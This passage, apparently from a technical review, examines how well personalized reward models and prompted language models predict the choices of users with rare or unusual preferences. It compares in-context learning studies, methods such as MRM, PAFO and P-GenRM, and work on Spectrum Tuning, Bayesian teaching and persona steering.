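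In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the competition to separate circuits in a two-layer transformer. Each task was a table of probabilities for moving between ten states, and the model had to predict the next state in a sequence. One circuit recognizes which training task produced the sequence, and another estimates the probabilities directly from the sequence. The first circuit needs fewer examples but works only for stored tasks.

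With fewer than about 94 training tasks, the model learned to recognize the tasks before the general circuit could form, but with more, the general circuit formed first. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold, which supports the idea that the two are in a race. With up to about 7,000 tasks, a figure extrapolated from how long the switch took with fewer tasks, the model would still switch to memorizing if training continued long enough. Beyond that number, it seems unable to store the tasks, so generalization should last.

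Researchers disagree about whether transformers trained on linear regression keep generalizing as training continues. Raventós and colleagues extended the training of a small transformer to two million steps, and above a threshold of at least 16,384 training tasks, it continued to approach ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues object that a model can approach ridge regression and the memorizing predictor at the same time. In their runs with 256 and 512 training tasks, transformers moved closer to both, but faster toward the memorizing predictor. Those runs had far fewer tasks than the original threshold, and the training setups differed, so the objection does not settle what happens above it. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the switch to memorizing could also take practically forever when there are so many tasks that the two predictors nearly agree.

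They also dispute that generalizing transformers are "non-Bayesian", the term used in the 2023 paper's title. Ridge regression is the correct Bayesian method when the prior is the normal distribution that produced the training tasks, and it looks non-Bayesian only if the prior has to be the list of training tasks. On this view, deriving a prior from counts of training users is still valid for a model that minimizes its training loss, but a bias toward simple rules can lead a real model to a broader prior.

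### Whether the escape carries over to people

All the regression tasks used the same features, and new tasks differed only in their weights. A personalized reward model with fixed base functions has the same structure, so the regression results are encouraging for users with new combinations of familiar tastes. They are not encouraging for Carla, who values citations twice as much as brevity, because no base function measures citations. Her reward is at an angle of about 63° to the span of the base functions. If the two features vary independently and by the same amount, the model would leave 80 percent of the variation in her rewards unexplained, according to the formula of Kwon and colleagues. Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to all their training tasks.

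Linear tasks are also symmetric. Rotating the sphere turns any task into any other, and one procedure solves them all. Preferences may have no such symmetry. A model that has learned how much various users like brevity can apply the same skill equally well to warmth, if it can measure warmth. But consoling someone in the language of their faith requires information about what that faith teaches about death, which the model can't get from practice with brevity. Goddard and colleagues tried tasks with less symmetry by replacing the linear functions with small neural networks. The threshold moved to about 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew the networks' parameters, and in the 60° case the error no longer rose steadily with distance from the training tasks.

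If the explanation by Wurgaft and colleagues is right, learning tasks beyond the training distribution also requires a general rule that is simpler than a list of the training tasks. Least squares is such a rule for regression, but there may not be one for human taste. A model could use a rule such as "continue whatever pattern this user's choices show", but it would still have to decide which of many patterns to continue. If a few hundred stereotypes predict most training users well, storing them may be simpler than learning a more general rule.

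The number of training tasks is a poor guide to how many people a developer would need, because raters may be far less independent than the regression tasks. If 32,768 raters follow just 50 patterns with small individual variations, their data are much closer to 50 tasks than to 32,768. Recruiting more people who follow those patterns would be like adding tasks to a narrow cap, which helped only inside the cap in the experiments.

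The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights, much more slowly than the volume of possible tasks, which grows exponentially. Nobody has tested this trend beyond 32 weights, but if it held, a problem with 1,000 independent features would need about two million tasks, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could in principle gather data from that many people, but a typical paid rating project could not.

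Most users also supply far less evidence than the regression models received. Those models had 16 examples for eight weights or 50 for ten, and each example included a numerical rating. Three noise-free ratings can determine at most three of eight independent weights, so a model with no other information about the user would, on average, leave at least five eighths of the variation unexplained. Ana's three choices carry even less information, because each shows only which of two answers she liked better. With so few choices, a model that stays close to a good prior will usually predict better than one with a much broader prior, so moving beyond the training prior may matter most for long-term users.

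A new user may also ask about different things than the training users did. In the main regression experiments, the inputs had the same distribution in training and testing, and only the weights changed. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed when the inputs shifted. In their own experiment restricting the training inputs to a cap, they saw a less regular transition at about 105°. An assistant trained on comparisons of office emails could misjudge a user's taste in bedtime stories, even if the same few features explained preferences in both.

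Goddard and colleagues also tested a classification task, which resembles real preference data in that each example has one of two labels, as a comparison has one of two outcomes. The transition appeared again, at about 135°. But the weights determined the labels without error, whereas people choose inconsistently. In linear regression, noise had raised the threshold.

Nobody knows how to convert these thresholds into requirements for a language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity, and Yadlowsky and colleagues make a similar point about classes of functions. Pretraining text is vastly more varied than the data in these experiments, which should favor learning general rules, but a large model can also memorize vastly more. Experiments on small transformers therefore cannot show whether a language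 model will apply general rules or rely on what it memorized when it responds to an unusual person.

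## How accurate personalized reward models are for rare users

Researchers can test personalized reward models on people's actual choices, whereas the regression experiments used random numbers. On average, these models predict a person's choices only slightly better than a model that treats everyone alike, and some do worse. Studies disagree about rare users. One finds that accuracy for them is worse than chance, while another finds no disadvantage.

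### How the models use past choices

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, added a small transformer to a language model and trained the transformer by meta-learning on the preferences of several groups. Their method, GPO, gives the transformer a person's past choices along with the new answers. Attention lets it give more weight to past answers that resemble the new ones. A user's choice about descaling a kettle might therefore count for more when she asks about a dishwasher than about her knee.

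Variational Preference Learning (VPL) compresses a user's choices into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. An encoder network turns these choices into a bell curve over possible vectors, and the reward model scores answers using a vector drawn at random from that curve. The reward model therefore has to produce sensible scores for a region of vectors, including some that no training user had.

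Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed PAL, which fits each person's weights over prototypes instead of the base functions that *LoRe* uses. One version gives each person an ideal point and assigns higher rewards to answers closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share. If only length mattered and the two prototypes were 50 and 300 words, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would give a person an ideal of 200 words. No weights could give an ideal of 500 words, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL does not generalize to users outside the range of its prototypes.

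Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) learns the starting weights for its base functions. In training, it takes one gradient step on a tenth of a user's comparisons and measures the error on the rest. It then adjusts the starting weights and the base functions to reduce the error after that step.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) combine ideas from VPL and *LoRe* in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They note that when each user supplies few choices, VPL's vectors can stop carrying any information about the user. Their method, VRF, turns each choice into a bell curve over a shared space of preferences and multiplies the curves, so the result narrows as choices accumulate. A base function gets more weight the closer this curve lies to its base preference. VRF also moves its prediction toward 50 percent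 when the base functions disagree about a pair of answers. With an expected reward difference of 2, the predicted probability that the user prefers the higher-scoring answer is 88 percent if the base functions all agree, but 78 percent if the reward differences they give have a variance of 4.

### Why equal scores for new users prove little

Cai and colleagues compared most of these methods on PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models and scored the replies. They split 1,287 users at random into two equal groups, trained on one group, and tested on the other after giving the models a few of each person's choices. They repeated this with 20 different splits.

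MRM correctly predicted 64.8 percent of choices by seen users and 64.9 percent by unseen users. A model without personalization, trained on the same data, reached 64.3 and 64.2 percent. GPO and VPL were about as accurate as that model, LoRe was about a point worse, and PAL was almost three points worse. In its own tests on PRISM, with a much smaller language model, VRF gained somewhat more from personalization. It reached 62.1 percent for seen users and 61.6 percent for unseen ones, compared with about 60 percent without personalization.

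VRF's larger improvement was in how well its probabilities matched users' actual choices. The model without personalization had a log loss of 0.686 nats on PRISM, barely better than the 0.693 nats from predicting 50 percent every time. It was right about 60 percent of the time but far too confident when it was wrong. VRF lowered the loss to 0.635 nats.

A model that is about as accurate for unseen users as for seen ones may still be unable to adapt to rare users. A random split puts the same mixture of people in both groups. If 1 percent of PRISM users share an unusual preference, about six of them land in each group, so the model has trained on people like those it is tested on. These users also hardly affect the average. If accuracy for them fell from 65 to 35 percent, the average would drop by 0.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.4 points between splits in MRM's average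 for unseen users.

A random split of users can show whether a method has fitted its training users too closely. Lee and colleagues tested PReF, which also uses shared base functions, on simulated users with very diverse tastes. It predicted 94.4 percent of choices by seen users but only 81.1 percent by unseen ones, while VRF predicted 95.6 and 95.1 percent. Chen and colleagues found a much wider gap for P-DPO, which treats all unseen users alike. On a dataset where most users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones, its accuracy fell from 91 percent for seen users to 55 percent for unseen ones. PAL's accuracy fell only from 93 to 92 percent when it had ten choices from each new user. However, its training data included both preferences, so the new users were of familiar types.

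To test how accurate a personalized reward model is for atypical users, a researcher would have to remove everyone with a particular preference from the training data and then test the model on those people, much as Goddard and colleagues removed a region of the sphere.

### The worst-served tenth of users

Cai and colleagues also ranked users by how well each model predicted their choices. For the tenth of PRISM users whose choices it predicted least well, MRM was right only 37.9 percent of the time. This is worse than random guessing, which suggests that the model is badly wrong about some people's preferences.

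Luck could produce the same figure, though. If each user had ten test choices and the model's true accuracy were 65 percent for everyone, about 9.5 percent of users would still have four or fewer choices predicted correctly, and the worst tenth would average 37.4 percent. The calculation also reproduces the results for the worst fifth and the worst half.

| Users | MRM, seen users | MRM, unseen users | Chance alone, ten choices each |
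|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Worst 20% | 43.4% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Worst 50% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 52.8% |

The comparison depends on how many test choices each user had. Users averaged six conversations, half of which went into the test set, and a conversation can include several choices. Lee and colleagues' split of PRISM had about nine test choices per user, for which chance gives 37.1 percent. With 20 choices, chance would give 46 percent, and MRM's lower figure would then suggest real differences between users.

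If each user had about ten test choices, the tenth with the lowest accuracy may be mostly ordinary users who scored low by chance. A few users could still be very hard to predict. If true accuracy were 45 percent for 1 percent of users and slightly above 65 percent for the rest, the lowest tenth would average only about half a point less than if every user's true accuracy were 65 percent. That difference is within the variation between splits. A researcher could separate chance from real difficulty by identifying the lowest-scoring users from half of each user's test choices and measuring their accuracy on the other half.

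The Reddit TLDR dataset has far more data per person. Each of its 40 annotators compared about 3,750 pairs of summaries, which leaves nearly 1,900 for testing. With that many test pairs, chance moves an annotator's score by only about one point. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, the worst four annotators would average about two points below the mean. Cai and colleagues report that existing methods did much worse on the hardest users in this dataset too, though their accuracy fell below that of a coin toss only on PRISM. Some TLDR annotators therefore seem harder to predict than others.

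But forty people are too few to study rare preferences. A preference held by one person in 100 has only a one-in-three chance of appearing among them. Chen and colleagues add that the people who labeled this dataset followed a strict rubric, so their choices partly reflect the rubric rather than their own preferences. That may be why personalization helped so little. Even with 50 choices from each new user, MRM reached 69.0 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for the model without personalization.

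### Giving more weight to hard users

MRM's training objective deliberately favors users whose choices it predicts poorly. After the model has adapted to a user, training multiplies that user's loss L by

weight = 1 / (1 + e^−((L − τ)/γ))

Cai and colleagues set the threshold τ to the median loss of the users in the current training step, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around τ. They used a γ of 0.5 and two users per step. If one user has a loss of 1.0 and the other 0.4, the threshold is 0.7 and the weights are 0.65 and 0.35, so the first user counts almost twice as much as the second.

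The weighting helped very little. When Cai and colleagues removed it, accuracy for the worst tenth fell from 37.9 to 37.5 percent for seen users and to 37.2 percent for unseen ones. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 and 0.4 points respectively, so the weighting helped the worst users hardly more than everyone else. In another test, concentrating each training step on the hardest 10 percent of users lowered overall accuracy, and the worst users did worse than when training focused on the hardest 20 or 50 percent.

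One reason may be that rare users and inconsistent users can both have a high loss. Someone who picks the answer they like better only 62 percent of the time produces an average loss of 0.66 nats, even if the model has learned their tastes perfectly. A very consistent user whose tastes the model has not learned at all produces 0.69 nats. The objective gives these two people nearly the same weight, although more training can improve predictions only for the second.

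The adjustment is also modest. According to the counting argument, doubling a type's weight in training doubles its prior odds. In the two-type example, each choice multiplied the odds by four, so doubling the prior odds has about the same effect as half a choice from a rare user.

### When few other users agree

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested rare preferences directly, using two datasets of simulated users. One came from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), which collected eight good answers to each of about 10,000 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. A simulated user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the ten scores, with different weights for each user. Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim these users closely resemble people.

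Zhao and colleagues created 100 such users, each with 20 training comparisons and 20 test comparisons between the user's favorite and least favorite answers. For each user, they calculated how often the other 99 would make the same choices, and they called the 15 users with the lowest agreement the minority. They chose the weights so that almost every user follows only one of the ten reward models. The minority therefore represents very few distinct tastes, which count as minority tastes because they conflict with the others.

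In the other dataset, DSP, each prompt has five answers in different styles, and each user has one style that they always prefer. Of 500 simulated users, 60 percent prefer the academic style and 25 percent the business style. The minority consists of three groups, each 5 percent of users, who prefer the literature, entertainment and plain styles.

The table shows how often each model predicted choices correctly. P-RLHF is a method that learns a separate vector for each known user.

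| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO was less accurate than random guessing for minority users in both datasets. On PersonalLLM, it was far less accurate for them than the model without personalization, but slightly more accurate for the majority. A random split would not have shown this. When Lee and colleagues tested a model without personalization on users simulated in the same way, it scored 90.3 percent for seen users and 90.5 percent for unseen ones.

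Slow learning from a low prior cannot explain the results on DSP. Only users who prefer literature ever choose the literary answer, so a single past choice identifies them with certainty, however rare they are. After seeing one such choice, an ideal Bayesian model that recognized the five styles would make no mistakes.

GPO and VPL instead performed almost like a model that ignores the user and ranks the styles by popularity. Such a model would always put the academic and business answers above the other three. Each test comparison pairs the user's favorite style with a randomly chosen alternative, so the model would be right about 25 percent of the time for minority users. GPO and VPL scored between 31 and 34 percent. They had apparently not learned to use the evidence from rare users, much as small models failed to learn rare tasks in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

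P-RLHF avoided most of the problem, so training on a lopsided population doesn't always make predictions for the minority inaccurate. But every test user was also a training user, so P-RLHF had already learned a vector for each of them, which it would not have for a new user.

### Reweighting and distillation

The simplest remedy is to weight minority examples more heavily in training. Zhao and colleagues tried weights between 1.1 and 1.3. Compared with P-RLHF alone, reweighting raised minority accuracy by about three points on both datasets. Majority accuracy rose by 0.8 points on PersonalLLM and fell by two points on DSP. The team chose the weight partly to protect the majority, so stronger reweighting might have helped the minority more but hurt the majority more too.

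PAFO tries to avoid this trade-off by training specialists. It starts with a P-RLHF model trained on everyone and trains a separate copy of it further on each minority group. It then trains one of these copies on the full dataset, using the specialists as teachers. For each pair of answers, this new model is trained to match both the user's actual choice and the probability predicted by the specialist for that user's group. If the literature specialist scores a poem two points above a plain answer, the new model is trained towards an 88 percent probability that the user prefers the poem. This process, called distillation, combines the specialists' knowledge in one model, which doesn't need a user's group label after training.

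Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a user who prefers literature and asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt. One answer rhymes, and the other is a plain list. P-RLHF's scores imply a 2 percent probability that the user prefers the rhyming answer, and PAFO's imply 66 percent.

PAFO raised minority accuracy by almost five points over P-RLHF in both datasets without hurting the majority, so P-RLHF accounts for most of PAFO's much larger lead over GPO. PAFO's advantage over reweighting is uncertain for the PersonalLLM minority, because the 15 users made only 300 test choices in total. PAFO predicted 225 of these correctly and reweighting predicted 220. On DSP, PAFO's clearer advantage was that it avoided the accuracy loss that reweighting caused for the majority.

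The specialists were much more accurate for the minority, at 86.7 percent on PersonalLLM and 82.7 percent on DSP, but their accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5 and 49.4 percent. Distillation preserved only about a third of the minority's gain from specialization.

Applying PAFO to real people would also require a way to identify the minority. In the PersonalLLM simulation, Zhao and colleagues could calculate what every user would think of every other user's answers. Real users judge different answers to different questions, so a developer would have to estimate how unusual each person is from only a few choices, which can make someone who chooses carelessly look like someone with rare tastes.

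### Equal accuracy across clusters

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found no such disadvantage among real people. The paper's language model, also called P-GenRM, reads three of a user's past choices and writes a description of what the user probably wants in the current situation. It turns the description into weighted criteria, which it uses to score the answers.

On a filtered version of PRISM with 720 users, P-GenRM correctly predicted 65.3 percent of choices. Zhang and colleagues then sorted the choices into 50 clusters according to the written descriptions. The clusters ranged from 18 to 930 choices. When each cluster counted equally, the average accuracy was 65.2 percent, so the researchers concluded that the model was not favoring the majority.

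A 70-billion-parameter model without personalization did lose accuracy by this measure, scoring 63.4 percent over choices but 60.6 percent over clusters. The small clusters therefore seem to contain preferences that differ somewhat from the average, and P-GenRM predicted them more accurately.

P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58 to 75 percent across clusters, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points in clusters of the median size, 105 choices. The results are consistent with equal accuracy in every cluster, but most clusters are too small to rule out differences of several points.

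The clusters are also a poor measure of rarity, because they depend on the model's own descriptions. If P-GenRM wrongly describes a user who loves rhyming answers as typical, that user's choice is assigned to a large cluster, where one more error has little effect on accuracy. The users it describes least accurately may therefore be hidden among the majority. Conversely, a small cluster may contain a common preference about an unusual subject. The same person can also appear in several clusters, because the descriptions change with the situation.

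P-GenRM can also score answers using the histories of similar users. Accuracy on PRISM rose to 68.1 percent when Zhang and colleagues averaged 16 scores based on the user's own history with scores from eight similar users. It fell to 64.6 percent with 16 similar users, and was only 57.7 percent with eight similar users and no scores from the user's own history. Rare users have fewer similar users to draw on, so this technique probably helps them less.

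### Why the studies disagree

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on people who were not among its training users but came from the same population. Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on simulated users who had rare tastes but were included in its training data. Neither study shows how accurate a model is for a real person who has rare tastes and is new to the model.

Accuracy for rare users also depends on the choice of model. On DSP, minority accuracy was 36 points higher with P-RLHF than with GPO, although both trained on the same lopsided data. P-GenRM describes the user's preferences in words and can draw on what its language model learned about people in pretraining, so it might serve rare users better than GPO does. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on filtered PRISM data with an 8-billion-parameter model, P-GenRM scored 65.3 percent, while GPO, VPL and PAL scored between 57 and 58 percent.

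Real people also choose much less consistently than simulated users, which makes any disadvantage for rare users smaller and harder to detect. Suppose a rare user disagrees with the majority on a third of all questions, and a model always predicts the majority's favorite. If everyone always picked the answer they like better, the model would be right 100 percent of the time for majority users and 67 percent for the rare user. If people did so only 70 percent of the time, the figures would be 70 and 57 percent. The gap would shrink from 33 points to 13, which is less than the standard error of more than 16 points in the rare user's accuracy with nine test choices.

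## Whether prompted language models can follow an unusual user

Pretraining text contains almost every human outlook, including many that never appear in a set of preference comparisons. A large language model may therefore give some probability to users who are missing from its preference data. If so, the limit set by the support of the user distribution would rarely apply. Perhaps no paid rater shares the retired engineer's wish for every answer to open with the strongest objection, but many referee reports and debate transcripts on the web open that way.

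Theory gives this objection some support. *Everything Is Prediction*, an account of machine learning as Bayesian inference, treats a prompt as evidence about which concept from the pretraining text applies, as do Xie and colleagues. A user's choices would then only have to select an outlook the model has already learned.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*. They gave a pretrained model a written description of a user's preferences without changing its weights. The model's answers suited the user much better than without the description, so it must already have been able to produce such answers. But a person had worked out the preferences from the user's past interactions. To automate this step, the researchers trained an encoder that turns a few interactions into a short list of numbers, which adjusts the model's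 behavior. The encoder learns from a population of training users, so it reintroduces a prior over users, even though the language model's training text covers a far wider range of people.

### Having a pattern and moving to it

To serve an unusual user, a model must be able to produce the kind of answer they want and must switch to it based on what they write or choose. If the user writes "start with the strongest objection", a good assistant will probably comply. But if they only keep choosing answers that start this way, the model has to infer the rule, and its prior favors more common explanations for those choices.

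The prior can prevail even when the evidence should settle the matter, as *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped by the problem they are trained to solve* (2024) explains. A language model looks for the most probable output given its input, and by Bayes' theorem

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When only one output fits the input, the first factor is zero for every other output, so the second, the output's general probability, should make no difference. The paper's example is rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, so every coded message has exactly one solution. But a model only estimates these likelihoods, and a small error is enough to make the output's general probability matter again.

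Suppose the engineer's record fits only the objection-first pattern, which one user in 2,000 has. The record's likelihood should be 1 under that pattern and 0 under the common one. If the model instead assigns it a likelihood of 0.01 under the common pattern, the odds in favor of the common pattern are 1,999 × 0.01, or about 20 to 1.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as having in-context steerability if information in the input can override the model's prior and move it to a new distribution of outputs. The model has to keep many possible patterns open at first, then give the evidence the right weight. The paper distinguishes this from capability elicitation, in which examples in a prompt bring out knowledge or a skill the model already has, such as translation.

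### What instruction tuning does to steerability

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it further to follow instructions. To measure how this affects steerability, Sorensen and colleagues compiled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many of them, a model sees some of one person's survey answers, ratings or choices between chatbot replies and has to predict the next one. In others, it has to predict random draws from an unknown distribution. The researchers compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They tried three prompt formats on each instruction-tuned model and kept its best result.

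Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. In nearly all the others, the difference was not significant. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction tuning trains a model to do. On eight benchmarks of general capabilities, by contrast, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The instruction-tuned models could still use examples in a prompt, and mainly had trouble when they had to follow a pattern specific to those examples.

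Instruction tuning hurt the models' probabilities more than their accuracy. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, the pretrained version was right 42.1 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4 percent. But their log losses were 1.50 and 4.10 nats, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 22 percent and less than 2 percent for the answer the person actually gave. The instruction-tuned model assigned very little probability to answers it did not predict, and an unusual user is especially likely to give one of those.

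Sorensen and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why instruction-tuned models have trouble learning from examples. Instruction tuning may create priors so strong that examples can hardly override them, train too heavily on tasks with a single correct answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. Another of their experiments fits the first hypothesis. They gave the models a description of a setting and a question, with no examples, and compared the probabilities of the possible answers with the true distribution. The instruction-tuned version was further from the truth than the pretrained one in 20 of 21 comparisons. This shows that its prior was poor, but not that the prior caused the trouble with learning from examples.

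### Retraining a model to be steerable

The paper's method, Spectrum Tuning, trains a pretrained model on about 39,000 sequences from these tasks. A sequence might contain a description of a survey, followed by one respondent's questions and answers in random order. The training loss counts only the answers. The model has only the description and the question when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by matching the spread of answers in the whole population. It then does best by updating on what this respondent has already said. The counting argument therefore applies to many populations at once.

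Sorensen and colleagues tested the retrained models on tasks from sources they had kept out of training. The retrained models had a lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other, but their accuracy was about the same in ten comparisons, higher in three and lower in two. On tasks with free-text answers, the two versions usually tied. In the World Values Survey example, Gemma's accuracy rose to 42.6 percent and its loss fell to 1.36 nats. On a task about choosing flights, no version of any model exceeded 44 percent accuracy, and retraining lowered Llama's accuracy from 42 to 33 percent.

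Spectrum Tuning therefore mostly improved the models' probabilities rather than their guesses. The tests also average over people, so they don't show how much the models improved on the rarest respondents.

One variant of the experiment helps show whether instruction tuning erases unusual patterns or only makes them harder to elicit. On average, the instruction-tuned models' multiple-choice loss was 2.62 times that of the Spectrum-tuned ones. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models themselves reduced this ratio to 1.08. Because the test tasks were new, the retraining could not simply have taught the models the answers, so they had apparently kept much of what they needed to follow different people.

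Spectrum Tuning has drawbacks for a developer who wants a chat assistant. The retrained models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard capability tests and often failed to follow precise requests such as "In five words".

### Learning a traveler's preferences

The flight task that Tsvilodub and colleagues used to study models' internal estimates comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). Each simulated user can have preferences about four features of a flight: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high values, a strong or weak preference for low values, or no preference. Excluding the user with no preferences at all leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 kinds of user. After each of the five rounds of recommendation and feedback, the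 researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights.

The models were compared with an ideal Bayesian assistant that starts by treating all 624 kinds of user as equally likely. People also played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 37% |
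| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3, the best of the untrained models, needed five rounds to reach the accuracy the Bayesian assistant had after one. Gemma learned nothing from the user's choices. Increasing the number of rounds from five to 30 made no meaningful difference, and neither did asking for step-by-step reasoning.

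Gemma was least accurate for unusual users. Qiu and colleagues asked it what preferences it expected before it had any evidence, then measured how far each simulated user was from the average of this prior. On a scale from 0 to about 2, accuracy after five rounds fell by about ten percentage points for each additional unit of distance. The paper notes that a model's stated prior may differ from the one that drives its recommendations, but the result is what one would expect if Gemma relied on its prior and hardly updated it.

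Gemma also failed to use some of what it had inferred. When the researchers asked it to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and calculated the best flight from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37 to 48 percent. But when they put the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences into the prompt in words, Gemma's own recommendations were right only 38 percent of the time. A written description of the user helped in the experiment by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, but it is not always enough, perhaps because comparing three flights on four features is harder than adjusting an answer to someone's tastes.

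### What a Bayesian teacher adds

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models either on the users' true choices or on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. They call the second method Bayesian teaching, and it worked better for all three models.

A likely reason is that the correct flight in the first round depends on preferences the model has not yet observed, whereas the Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far. Imitating the guesses therefore teaches a model what to conclude from each choice. Mistakes alone do not help, since Gemma reached only 45 percent when trained on correct answers with 40 percent of them replaced by random wrong ones.

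Tsvilodub and colleagues later found that the kind of training also affects how a model uses its estimates. They altered the model's internal estimate of one preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not. The model trained with Bayesian teaching passed this test 77 percent of the time, while the one trained on correct answers passed 52 percent, which is close to chance.

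After Bayesian teaching, Gemma no longer did worse for users far from its prior. However, the training data contained all 624 kinds of user in equal numbers, so none was rare or unrepresented. Performance also depended on the teacher's prior. Gemma reached 76 percent when that prior made all users equally likely, 71 percent when it was the untrained Gemma's prior, and 66 percent when it was the opposite of the untrained Gemma's prior.

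The evidence from other tasks is more encouraging for users outside the training population. Training raised Gemma's accuracy on hotels from 37 to 66 percent. In a simulated web shop with real products, accuracy rose from 54 to 73 percent, though training directly on shopping data raised it to 84 percent. A shopper might want a machine-washable shirt or an easily assembled bed, preferences that have no equivalent in the flight data. Gemma must have learned something general about drawing conclusions from choices, besides anything it memorized about the 624 travelers.

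The team also tested the models on 500 real people, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. The untrained models predicted these choices fairly well from the start but did not improve with more evidence. Most people want similar things from a flight, and *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives "assuming everyone wants the cheapest option" as an example of a shortcut models take. A developer who tested an assistant mainly on typical travelers could easily miss that it never learns about unusual ones. Among participants whose choices always matched their stated preferences, the model with Bayesian teaching did much better than the untrained one.

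The language model also did better than the Bayesian assistant itself on real people. The Bayesian assistant assumes that users never make a careless choice, so it gives zero probability to any set of preferences that conflicts with even one choice. A single careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The language model had learned a less rigid version of the same procedure.

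### Unusual combinations of traits

Someone can also be unusual for combining traits that are each common. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls a persona, or described person, incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data. One example is a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are not rare as a group. In a Pew Research Center survey, 44.5 percent of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

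The prompts in this study named a demographic group and an opinion, and asked the model for statements that such a person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the given opinion or its opposite. Across seven models, the statements matched the opinion 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous personas, whose opinion is unusual for their group, than for congruous ones. The gap was widest in politics, where 92.5 percent of statements matched for congruous personas and 75.9 percent for incongruous ones. The models therefore often wrote the stereotypical opinion for a group even when the prompt stated the opposite.

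In the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, models trained on human feedback followed personas better than models trained only on example answers, averaging 90 and 81 percent. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduces steerability, but they tested a different ability. Their tasks often required a model to infer a person's pattern from examples, whereas Liu and colleagues stated the opinion outright, so the model mainly had to follow an instruction. The same training may therefore help a model follow preferences that a user states but make it worse at inferring them from the user's choices. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2, models built on it, and GPT-3.5, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

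More recent work describes people in greater detail. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 1,144 people with 26 attributes each and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each of them. The simulated people clustered together compared with 2,058 real respondents, a pattern the paper calls persona collapse. The share of real respondents with at least one simulated person close to them ranged from 6 to 80 percent, depending on the model. Adding more personas did little to fill the gaps.

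The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them the most. In each of these models, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations on average. Psychologists would call a difference of two between groups of people huge. The prompts may have contributed by assigning each trait a low, neutral or high level. Extra training on role-play reduced the share of real respondents with a simulated neighbor from 47 to 16 percent for a Llama model, and from 64 to 56 percent for a Qwen model.

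Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to correct the problem by training. They gave a model the backstories of real respondents from a Pew survey panel and had it predict each person's answers. Their method, QuirkyMind, adds a compact summary of the person to the prompt. Training pulls the model's internal representation of the person toward the answers the person gave and away from the alternatives. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 27–29 percent with a plain prompt to 38–41 percent.

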